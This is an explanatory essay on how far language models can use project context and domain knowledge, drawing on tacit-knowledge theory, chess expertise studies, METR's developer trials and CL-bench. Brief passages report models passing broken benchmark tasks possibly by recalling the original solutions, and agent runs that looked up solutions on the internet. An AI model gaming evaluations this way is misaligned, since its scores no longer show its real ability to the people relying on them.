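# Can language models use project context and domain knowledge as human experts do? How the choice of context limits their work

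## What does an insider know about a project, and what does a model see?

A language model is a program that produces text, including code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use such models to write software, review contracts and analyse data, often in projects that people have worked on for years. Those people know what the team tried and dropped, which customer insisted on an odd exception, and why one part of the design looks clumsy. This knowledge is called *project context*, while *domain knowledge* is what practitioners of a field share whichever project they work on. An accountant who has kept a firm's books for ten years knows why it writes off its delivery vans in three years, which other accountants couldn't tell from their general knowledge of depreciation.

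### What reaches a model

A model draws on two sources of knowledge, its training and its context. In training, developers adjust the numerical settings inside the model, its *weights*, until it predicts a vast body of text well. What the model learns this way is its *pre-trained knowledge*. This covers the textbook content of most fields, but it normally doesn't include a company's private files or anything that happened after the developers collected their text. The rest has to be supplied in the *context*, the text the model receives while it works: the user's request, standing instructions, attached documents, the conversation so far and the output of any tools.

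Models read text in *tokens*, each often a word or part of a word, and the *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can read at once. A long novel takes up a few hundred thousand tokens. An established company's code, contracts and messages can far exceed any context window, so a person or a program has to choose what to include, which is called *context selection*. One method is *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection for passages that seem relevant to the request and adds them to the context. Another is to have the model search as an *agent*, which is a model that works in steps by calling tools. It issues a command, such as one to search all the files for a word, other software runs the command, and the result joins the context before the model chooses its next step.

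An agent can open many files this way, but a file it never opens contributes nothing to its answer. When the session ends, the context is lost and the weights are unchanged. The next session therefore starts from the same pre-trained knowledge, unless developers train the model further or the agent has a *memory system*, which is software that stores notes from earlier sessions and puts some of them into later contexts.

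### A check that looks redundant

In an invented example, an online shop has a program that sends charges to a partner bank. The program gives each charge a number and never sends the same number twice. If the bank reports that a charge failed, the program tries again under a new number. Just before sending any charge, it also compares the customer and amount with charges from the last few minutes and holds back any match. This last check looks unnecessary to someone reading the code, because the numbers already prevent repeats and the program tries again only after a failure.

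The check exists because the bank once charged several hundred customers twice. Under heavy load, its system reported failures for charges it had completed, so the shop's program charged those customers again. An engineer wrote the check that night and explained it in a discussion thread about "the March incident", but didn't mention which part of the code she had changed. The shop's automated tests use a simulated bank that never misreports charges, so they pass with or without the check. Years later, the thread is in an archive, and the engineer is the only person left who remembers the incident. A manager now wants someone to simplify the payment code.

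### How experts hold what they know

Some of the knowledge the engineer uses is just not written down. It would take her a minute to annotate the check with the sentence about the bank. She may be unable to put other parts of her knowledge fully into words. The term *tacit knowledge* covers both kinds.

The classic case for the stronger kind comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, we can recognise a familiar face among a million but cannot say how. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) discusses riding a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle *a* while moving at speed *v* has to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*a*. This rule is correct but useless to a learner. A rider keeps her attention on the road and relies on many small bodily clues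 without attending to them. A pianist who attends to such clues by concentrating on his fingers can paralyse himself.

Polanyi's next argument applies more directly to written documentation. Someone who has never seen a car but has memorized a driving manual still has to find out which object each word refers to, and then practise until he no longer has to focus on the text. So even explicit instructions depend on a reader who can tell where they apply, and Polanyi concluded that wholly explicit knowledge is "unthinkable." He answered the objection that teachers pass on such skills by saying that the pupil has to discover the essential part himself, and afterwards cannot put it into words either.

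Most of his examples are physical or visual skills, and he extends the claim to all knowledge by argument. He does cite an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who gave people electric shocks after certain nonsense syllables. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock after those syllables, yet could not identify them. This is good evidence that people can hold knowledge they are unable to report. It doesn't show that nobody else could write that knowledge down, and the experimenters, who had the list of syllables, obviously could. In the payment program, anyone who knows the reason for the check can state it, but the engineer's sense of where else in the code the bank's false reports could do damage is harder to write down.

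Domain knowledge also changes what a person takes in from the material she looks at. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then had them rebuild the positions from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first try, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

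To find out what the master was seeing, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between placing one piece and the next. Players placed pieces in quick bursts separated by pauses of more than two seconds, and the pieces within a burst tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a colour. Chase and Simon took each burst to be a *chunk*, a familiar group that the player stores as one item. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were of three types: chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, and clusters of pieces of one colour. In middle-game positions, his first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.4 for the beginner. He also recalled nearly eight chunks, while the beginner recalled five. Chase and Simon had not expected this difference, because the master's memory for random boards was no better than anyone else's. They suggested that he might be organising chunks into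 larger groups, or filling in parts of the board from his general knowledge of such positions.

The 1973 study had a small sample of three players, only one of them a master, but its evidence for chunks has held up. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later re-test, confirmed the two-second boundary and found that its masters used substantially larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

One small result from the original experiment separates the two kinds of knowledge. The master recognised four of a further nine positions, but this hardly helped him. He placed 83 percent of the pieces correctly in those four and 79 percent in the others. He relied on his knowledge of chess, and knowing the particular position added almost nothing. A skilled programmer who is new to a project has a similar advantage. She sees a retry, a filter for duplicates and a time limit where a beginner sees forty lines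 of code. But the five-second memory test did not measure whether the master knew why a piece stood where it did. The bank's false reports left no pattern in the code that a skilled reader could recognise.

Experts also have to remember what they have taken in while they work with it, and ordinary short-term memory holds only a handful of items. In 1995 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts get around this limit by learning to use long-term memory as a workspace. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise* (Delaney, 2018) describes how experts link new information to what they already know through cues they can produce again later, and how those cues bring the information back when the task calls for it. Experiments later in the 1970s than Chase and Simon's work found that chess players remembered positions despite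 interruptions that should have disrupted rehearsal, and could remember more than one position at a time. These findings counted against Chase and Simon's assumption that players kept a position in mind by rehearsing pointers to familiar patterns.

An important part of this skill is choosing what to store, and the expert chooses by anticipating what she will need it for. Delaney recounts an experiment in which a woman with no chess experience learned to memorise positions in 50 hours. She could put the pieces back on the board, but what she had stored was no use for playing. The skill also does not automatically transfer to other subjects. Ericsson and Kintsch held that people acquire it in particular domains and do not gain a larger memory in general, according to Hambrick's (1998) summary of their paper.

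A rival account, template theory, holds that experts store large patterns (in chess, of perhaps a dozen pieces) with open slots for the details that vary. It explains expert memory mainly by these patterns, with less need for a learned storage technique. Delaney finds the dispute hard to settle, partly because long-term working memory is a verbal framework whose predictions are sometimes vague. Later studies also found that long, demanding interruptions somewhat impair comprehension, which Ericsson and Kintsch had not expected. In both theories, though, an expert's memory is already organised for use. The engineer in the example would remember the March incident when someone mentioned the payment code, without having to search for it.

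Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, applied this kind of argument to software in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He held that the main product of programming is the understanding that the programmers build up, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a *theory* in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, meaning that a person who has it can do the thing in question and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the outside world, why that part is as it is, and how best to change the program to meet a new demand.

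His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group received the full annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, the second group proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and would have ruined its simplicity. The first group spotted the problems at once and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without such advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

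Naur's other case concerns an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked with it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Teams at the customers' sites had full documentation and guidance, but regularly ran into problems that these programmers solved easily.

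Naur's explanation of why documents fall short is close to Polanyi's. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and no list of criteria can capture that resemblance, just as none can capture the likeness between two faces or two tunes. Newcomers therefore have to work alongside people who already have the theory. Once the team that holds the theory breaks up, the program is dead in Naur's sense, even if it still runs every day. He wrote that rebuilding the theory from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and he advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

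Two cases, which Naur knew from his own experience or from people involved, are weak support for such a strong claim. He had no controlled experiments, though he criticised the promoters of programming methods for lacking them. The compiler case also supports a more modest conclusion than his. The documentation discussed at length the facilities that the new group ignored, so at least some of the knowledge was written down and the group failed to use it. Naur himself allowed that a new team might revive a program with some effort, though with a theory that differs from the original. A different theory may be good enough for many purposes. A programmer who finds the old thread about the bank learns enough to leave the check alone, even though she does not learn everything the engineer understands.

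### The same request, put to an engineer, a newcomer and a model

If the manager gives the job to the engineer, she keeps the check and tidies the code around it. Since she knows that the check guards against one bank's faulty reports, she can also ask the bank whether it has replaced the system. If it has, she can delete the check safely. If a colleague is planning a refund feature that relies on the same reports, she can warn him before he writes it.

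The newcomer has worked in payments at other firms for ten years but has never heard of the March incident. She knows that double charging is a common accident in payments, and that odd-looking checks in code that handles money were often added after an earlier problem. She may look up who wrote the lines, ask around, and end up talking to the engineer. If she is in a hurry, she may trust the tests and delete the check. Either way, she will learn about the bank, from the engineer or from the complaints, and will then read the rest of the code differently. One can measure how far behind the insider she starts.

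The model receives the request, the file, and anything added by retrieval or its own searches. Its pre-trained knowledge may well include the same trade lore, so it could flag the check as suspicious too. It could search the archive for the function's name and miss the thread, which mentions only an incident in March. It could ask the manager, who does not know. If the thread never enters the context, the model cannot tell this check from a redundant one, and deleting it is a reasonable response to the request. A brilliant engineer given only the same text might well delete it too.

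### Recorded, selected, applied, kept

Knowledge of the old incident can protect next year's customers only if someone recorded the reason for the check, the context includes that record, the model applies it to the code, and it stays available for later sessions. Each condition can fail while the others hold, and the remedies have little in common.

If the engineer had never written the thread, the reason would exist only in her memory, and neither a larger context window nor a better search would help. Someone would have to ask her, or the shop would have to routinely write down such reasons as they arise. Even that may fail for knowledge she cannot put into words, and the best substitute may be Naur's, which is to have her review the changes.

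In the example, the record exists but is hard to find. Better retrieval, a link from the code to the thread, or a context window that holds more of the archive could help. Two measures of how well a search selects material are *recall*, the share of the needed material that it finds, and *precision*, the share of its results that are needed. If a search returns 200 threads, including the only one needed, its recall is perfect but its precision is 0.5%. The model then has to pick out that thread from the other 199.

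A model may also make mistakes with the right thread in its context. It might delete the check, move it after the charge has gone out, or keep it but write a refund feature that trusts the bank's failure reports. The new group in Naur's compiler story made this sort of mistake even though they had the documentation. Adding more text does not fix the problem, because the relevant text was already there. Better reasoning might help, or training in *context learning*, which means acquiring new knowledge from the context and applying it to a task.

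The following Monday, the engineer explains the incident and the model leaves the check in place. On Thursday, a colleague makes the same request in a new session, and the model removes it. A memory system, a note in the project's files that is loaded in every session, or further training can carry the explanation over. Retaining that one fact would be enough to keep the check. *Continual learning*, which means getting better at later tasks through experience of earlier ones, would also require the model to apply the lesson more widely, as the engineer did. After the incident, the engineer stopped trusting the bank's failure reports anywhere in the program, including in code that nobody had yet written.

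These failures look alike because in each case the check is gone and customers pay twice. An experimenter can tell them apart by supplying the missing information by hand. If the model keeps the check once the thread is in its context, the earlier failure was in selection. If it still deletes the check, the failure is in application. Repeating the request in a fresh session, without the thread, tests what the system has retained from the earlier one. If a search of everything the shop has written turns up no explanation, nobody recorded one, and the manager should ask the engineer for it before she leaves.

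## How much does it cost to lack project context?

The most direct way to measure the value of project context is to time two people, a newcomer and an insider, doing the same job. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, made this comparison on a small scale with its own code.

### Contractors against maintainers

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) took five recent issues from one of METR's internal repositories. A repository holds a project's code and history, and an issue is a written request to fix or add something. The maintainers, who look after the code and decide what goes into it, recorded how long each issue took them. Outside contractors tried the same issues. METR's contractors are professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience.

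Maintainers scored the solutions as if a colleague had submitted them. A solution got 1 if they could merge it (make it part of the project) as it stood, 0.75 if they had only small complaints, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rework. The last column of the table gives the average score of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the same tasks.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score | o1's score |
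|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stops with a "file not found" error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 | 0.875 |
| Add missing weights to a statistical resampling step | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of a two-part request | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 | 0 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, but the sample is tiny. Kwa and colleagues made six tasks from five issues by splitting one in two, and they give contractor times for only four of the tasks. One of those times comes from a slightly different version of the task, and the contractor who spent 113 minutes submitted a fix that still needed changes. The maintainers may also have worked out part of an answer when they first noticed the problem, before timing began.

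Project context accounts for only some of the gap. Contractors also lacked some domain knowledge. They asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a tool for tracking versions of data) and needed reminding about bootstrapping, a standard statistical method. The three models in the comparison, o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, knew the tools and methods, but all scored zero or close to zero on four of the six tasks. Kwa and colleagues had the impression that the models struggled with the larger context of a real codebase.

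METR compares models with people using a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. On METR's standard tests, the horizon was about 39 minutes for o1, 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9 for GPT-4o. In about 30 attempts, no model completed the task involving comments in ten files, although it took a maintainer five minutes at most and should, given these horizons, have been easy for all three.

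Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times were a better guide to the models' results. The fit is loose, because o1 did well on two tasks that took contractors over an hour but made no progress on another that took about as long. Still, METR uses the finding in its advice on reading the measure, explaining in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer with little or no prior context.

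If contractors also take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on larger jobs, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer roughly 0.4 to 1.6 hours. A model that could just manage such tasks would then be doing work that a maintainer finishes in under two hours.

The table gives some reason to doubt that the ratio would hold, because the ratios differ by more than a factor of three while the extra time is always between 64 and 93 minutes. The contractor seems to spend a fixed extra 80 minutes or so setting up the project, finding the right files and learning the tools, however small the fix. If so, the maintainer would need six and a half to seven hours for the eight-hour task, and the lack of context would hardly matter.

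A second comparison by Kwa and colleagues fits the idea that newcomers to a project spend extra time at the start learning the code. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with tests that check each solution. Annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors, who had not spent that time, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues estimated at under 15 minutes. On two issues estimated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, within the estimated range. However, the comparison covers only six issues, and the times for engineers who know the code were only estimated.

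None of these tasks lasted long enough for ignorance of a project's history to do much damage. In Naur's compiler example, the harm from newcomers' additions built up over ten years, so timing a single fix would not reveal it. A contractor who stays on a project also does most of the initial learning only once, while a model without a memory system reads much faster but has to relearn the project in every session.

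### Insiders working with AI tools

METR has also tested whether AI tools help people who already have the context. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

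The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The models date from early 2025 and before, so this result is out of date as a judgment of AI tools. The evidence on why the tools slowed people down is more lasting. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found support for five, two of which concern context. The first is familiarity. Before each task, developers rated how much experience they had with that type of work and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. On unfamiliar work it could help a great deal. One developer, who was new to a feature of the version-control system Git, estimated that he would have needed three more hours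 without AI.

The other cause is that the tools lacked the developers' tacit knowledge of their code. One developer compared AI to a new contributor and complained that it "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits." Another described a line that had to stay because older data or programs still depended on it, an odd case of backwards compatibility. The model lacked this information, and he found such things very hard to supply as context. His line resembles the duplicate check in the payment program.

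But the trial varied access to AI, not context. Even a well-informed assistant can save little time for a developer who already knows exactly which lines to change. The tools were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the tools' suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to establish any single cause, and they collected the familiarity ratings only in the second half of the study.

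A follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. The intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both include the possibility of no effect.

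These figures probably understate the gains, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most from AI tended to drop out. Some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others ran agents in the background while they did something else, which made their hours hard to count.

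*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found an effect in the same direction, estimating a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR (2026) studied transcripts from seven of its own technical staff and estimated that, in January 2026, agents cut the time needed for the tasks staff used them on by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analysis describes this range as a soft upper bound and suggests that the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

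So insiders working on their own projects have probably gone from losing time with AI to saving some. This is evidence against the claim that missing context makes models useless to experts. The tools may have improved because agents that search the repository now find context that the tools of early 2025 missed, or just because they make fewer mistakes. Insiders can also supply missing context in their requests and catch errors in review, so their results do not show how well a model would do alone.

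### What maintainers refuse to merge

In March 2026, METR published a review in which four maintainers of three well-known Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) judged 296 pull requests written by AI models working alone. A pull request is a proposed change submitted for the maintainers' approval. The five models ranged from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and their pull requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 296, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each pull request.

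Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes written by people that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the test scores.

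The gap looks larger when expressed as time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgement. These estimates are shaky because few issues in the benchmark take a very short or very long time, so METR had to extrapolate.

METR's categories do not show how many of the rejections came from missing project context. Maintainers could reject a change because it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality. The quality category includes both wordy code, which is bad in any project, and breaches of the project's own standards. A change may break other code because the model reasoned carelessly about a file it had read, or because of a dependency in a file it never opened. To separate these causes, each reviewer would have had to say whether a competent stranger with the same files could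 have avoided the fault.

The choice of projects probably also makes missing context seem less harmful than it is. Scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest are public and popular, so the models are likely to have seen their code and conventions in training, an advantage they would not have with a private payment system.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks by more than 20 open-source maintainers, each of which took its author over 40 hours to prepare. The agent receives a short task description and the project's general guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The maintainer lists the criteria for a good solution and marks as *blockers* those it must meet to be merged. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other gets a weighted score for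 the criteria it meets.

When Cognition published the benchmark in June 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By July, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest subset, compared with around 10% for the previous Opus model. Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. *FrontierCode 1.1*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that version 1.1 gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, for example by looking up a solution, and that the public leaderboard now uses version 2.0. Scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

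Models can score low on FrontierCode even when they have the context they need, so low scores are not a measure of missing context. In the one task that Lu and colleagues describe in detail, the agent has to write a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a C++ project. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the others straight to the error output. The result looks the same on screen, but if someone later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had therefore made this mistake a blocker. A good engineer could have avoided it on her first day, because the task description contained all the information she needed.

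### Ability, feedback and missing requirements

Weak ability, rather than missing context, is therefore a plausible explanation for rejected work, and the progress of newer models supports it. If Anthropic's two figures come from the same tasks with the same guidelines, the score on the hardest subset tripled without the model getting more project context. In METR's review, code quality also varied between models, although all five worked on the same repositories. Maintainers found GPT-5's code much worse than that of the Anthropic models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

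The two explanations overlap, though. Part of an engineer's skill is noticing a project's conventions and opening more files to confirm them. A stronger model may score higher because it finds and uses more of the available context. But even a stronger model cannot recover a reason that appears nowhere in the material, such as the reason for the duplicate check.

Another possible explanation is that the models in METR's review had only one attempt. Human developers usually submit a change, read the maintainers' comments and revise it, and the human changes in METR's comparison had already been accepted into their projects. METR therefore does not treat its result as evidence of a basic limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

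Review comments are also one of the main ways newcomers pick up project context. If the model deletes the duplicate check, a maintainer may reply with the story of the bank, and the second attempt will be fine. That success would not by itself show whether the model had needed the fact about the bank or only a warning to look again at something it could have worked out.

Sometimes a model fails because the task itself is broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, investigator agents examined each one with access to the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers per task, and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%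 of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of it.

Some of the task descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests checked and nobody could reasonably infer, and others were misleading. Some tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution and so failed correct work. These faults make models look worse than they are, and an experimenter could mistake any of them for a lack of context. Tests that check too little, another common fault, inflate scores by letting incomplete solutions pass.

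The pass rates show that models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best score on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all of them could score at most 70%. So the top model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original solution.

Faulty tests seem to explain little of METR's result. In a small check, maintainers in the study reviewed 31 AI changes that had *failed* the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. The main finding concerns changes that passed, which overly strict tests could not have rejected.

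OpenAI's investigators distinguished between two kinds of gaps in task descriptions. Some are harmless because someone can fill them by studying the nearby code and the project's conventions. For others, the missing requirement isn't in the repository either. Many of the tasks began as exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the requirement may have been obvious to the people involved. A benchmark should drop such tasks as unfair, although they are ordinary in a workplace, where an employee can ask someone.

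### What a clean test would hold fixed

To measure how much missing context hurts a model's work, an experimenter would have to give the same model the same tasks with and without the context, and keep everything else equal, including the tools, token limit, number of attempts and amount of feedback. The project should be private, or too new to be in any model's training data. The graders should know the project well but not know whether the model had the context.

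Choosing the tasks is harder. Every requirement the graders enforce must appear either in the task description or in the context that one group of runs receives. Otherwise the test repeats the fault that OpenAI found. But the description cannot contain all of them, because a request to "keep the protection against the bank's false reports" would give away what the test is meant to withhold. One safeguard is to have an insider try each task first with only the short description. If she fails, the task is broken. The context also mustn't contain the finished solution, or the model could copy it.

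A third group of runs should receive the same amount of irrelevant text from the same project, to measure whether and how much extra text changes a model's behaviour regardless of its content. Tests of instruction files, the notes that some projects keep for agents, cover part of this design, but these files contain only what someone thought to write down.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that maintainers accept 40% of a model's changes when it has only the code, 38% when it also has irrelevant records, and 65% when it instead has the records an insider would pick. The right records would then raise the acceptance rate by about 25 percentage points. Since the insider picked those records, the model's search could not be the reason maintainers still reject 35% of the changes. Some rejections would come from mistakes in using the records, some from general weakness in the model, and some from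 the lack of information that the insider knew but didn't think to include.

The same design, used with people, could show whether the contractors in METR's comparison needed a fixed amount of extra time to get started or a constant multiple of the maintainers' time. Each contractor would do several issues in one repository, some short and some lasting days, and a maintainer's time would be recorded for each issue. If the extra 80 minutes shrinks after the first issue and stays small on the long ones, it was time spent getting started. If long issues still take contractors many times as long as maintainers, project context helps far more than an afternoon's reading can.

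## Can a model learn a new domain from the text it is given?

To test whether a model can apply what it reads, researchers must ensure that it has the right text and doesn't already know the answer. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese technology company Tencent and Fudan University, built the benchmark CL-bench for this purpose and released it in February 2026. Each task includes all the text the model needs, so the model doesn't have to search for it, and the text covers material that models are unlikely to know from training.

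### Invented laws and altered facts

Domain experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Some invented their material, such as a fictional country's legal system and its precedents. Others altered real material, such as a historical event or a scientific definition, or drew on narrow specialist fields and newly published manuals. The inputs average 10,400 tokens and never exceed 65,000. About half of the tasks build on the answers to earlier tasks in the same context.

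Dou and colleagues tested ten models from 2025. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1%, while GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-5.1, solved 18.1%. Without the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, so nearly all its successes depended on the text it was given. Models can learn from unfamiliar text, but on most tasks these models didn't learn or apply enough of it to satisfy the experts.

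The benchmark has four categories. The last column of the table averages the ten models' published scores.

| Category | What the context contains | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Specialist knowledge, such as a new financial instrument | 663 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Rule system application | Formal rules, such as those of a new game or programming language | 566 | 23.7% | 17% |
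| Procedural task execution | Procedures, such as manuals and workflows | 471 | 23.8% | 19% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Data or a simulated environment whose laws the model must work out | 199 | 18.1% | 12% |

Dou and colleagues say scores in the last category are low because inferring laws from evidence is harder than applying laws stated in the text. Their more detailed results only partly fit this explanation. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score, but only 16.8% of those based on observational records. Most models solved less than 11% of the tasks based on simulated environments. The contexts in this category are also the longest, at 16,700 tokens on average.

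How a task uses knowledge can matter more than the field it comes from. Every model solved over 29% of the tasks that involved applying laws and regulations, where the text reads like a reference manual and the model has to find the right provision. Legal advice tasks, which required the model to identify the parties to a dispute, weigh the evidence and reason from general principles, were harder. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 percentage points lower on them than on the first kind.

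Scores also fell as contexts got longer. Most models solved roughly 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, and 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. Longer contexts may also contain harder material, so length alone may not explain the decline. One graph in the paper has an axis with no unit that extends beyond 120,000, although the longest input is 65,000 tokens. The axis probably counts characters. At about four characters per token, typical for English, the graph's shortest group (up to 15,000) and longest group (over 120,000) roughly match the token groups in the appendix.

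### The missing airspace request

In one CL-bench task, the model assists operators of a delivery drone fleet. Its context includes documentation for the fleet's control software, covering navigation, payload and safety. The model must turn each request into precise commands and explain them. It may use only the functions in the documentation. If a request is unsafe, it must refuse and offer a safe alternative.

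An operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous goods to Sector 4 in gusty wind. He tells the model to bypass the safety checks by calling `force_launch_override()`, a function that does not exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro detected this and refused. But its alternative plan left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, the mandatory request for legal clearance, even though its explanation mentioned a related error code. The plan also did not fill in the drone's number or destination, which the operator had given. The answer met two of the four criteria and scored zero.

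The documentation for the missing step was already in the context, so better retrieval could not have helped. Gemini 3 Pro applied the rule that the operator's request drew attention to but missed one he hadn't mentioned.

### How all-or-nothing scoring works

The experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no questions per task as grading criteria, covering facts, calculations, procedure, completeness and format. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. The published code, Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench*, gives zero to an empty answer and grades only the final answer, not the model's reasoning.

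This standard suits the drone task, since launching without clearance would be illegal. It seems harsher in a physics task that asks for the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field. GPT-5.2 calculated the angle correctly from a table of positions, and many teachers would have given it most of the marks. But it failed because it did not justify the field direction it had assumed or state the units of the positions.

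Under this rule, if a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, and the criteria are independent, it solves a task with *n* criteria with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 16.6, this is about 25%, close to GPT-5.1's actual result. A model that solved a quarter of the tasks could therefore be meeting 92% of the criteria. Raising that figure to 98% would lift its score to about 72%.

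However, the assumption that the criteria are independent is doubtful, and later measurements of GPT-5.1 contradict it. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the model on the full benchmark with medium reasoning effort. It met 76% of the criteria and solved 22.55% of the tasks. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 76% of them would solve only about 1% of tasks with the average 16.6 criteria.

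GPT-5.1 solved over twenty times as many tasks as it would have if its errors were independent, because they are concentrated in certain tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, and within a task, one misread rule can spoil every step that depends on it. Answers with fewer criteria are also more likely to meet them all, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if half of the tasks had only five criteria each, independent errors would give an overall score of about 13%.

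GPT-5.1's typical failure is a partly correct answer with several faults, although Zhong and colleagues describe most failures as near-misses. The model missed exactly one criterion in 281 tasks, or 15% of the benchmark, so forgiving a single miss would raise its score to about 37%. But those tasks make up only a fifth of its failures. It met an average of 72% of the criteria per task, including the tasks it solved completely, so its failed answers must have met only about 64% on average.

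The grader can also make mistakes. Dou and colleagues had two other models grade the answers, and the grades matched GPT-5.1's more than 90% of the time. Human annotators checked 100 of GPT-5.1's gradings and found over 90% of them accurate. These figures are only limited reassurance, because most answers fail and a grader can score well just by rejecting most of them. If one in five answers deserves to pass, a grader that rejected everything would be right 80% of the time.

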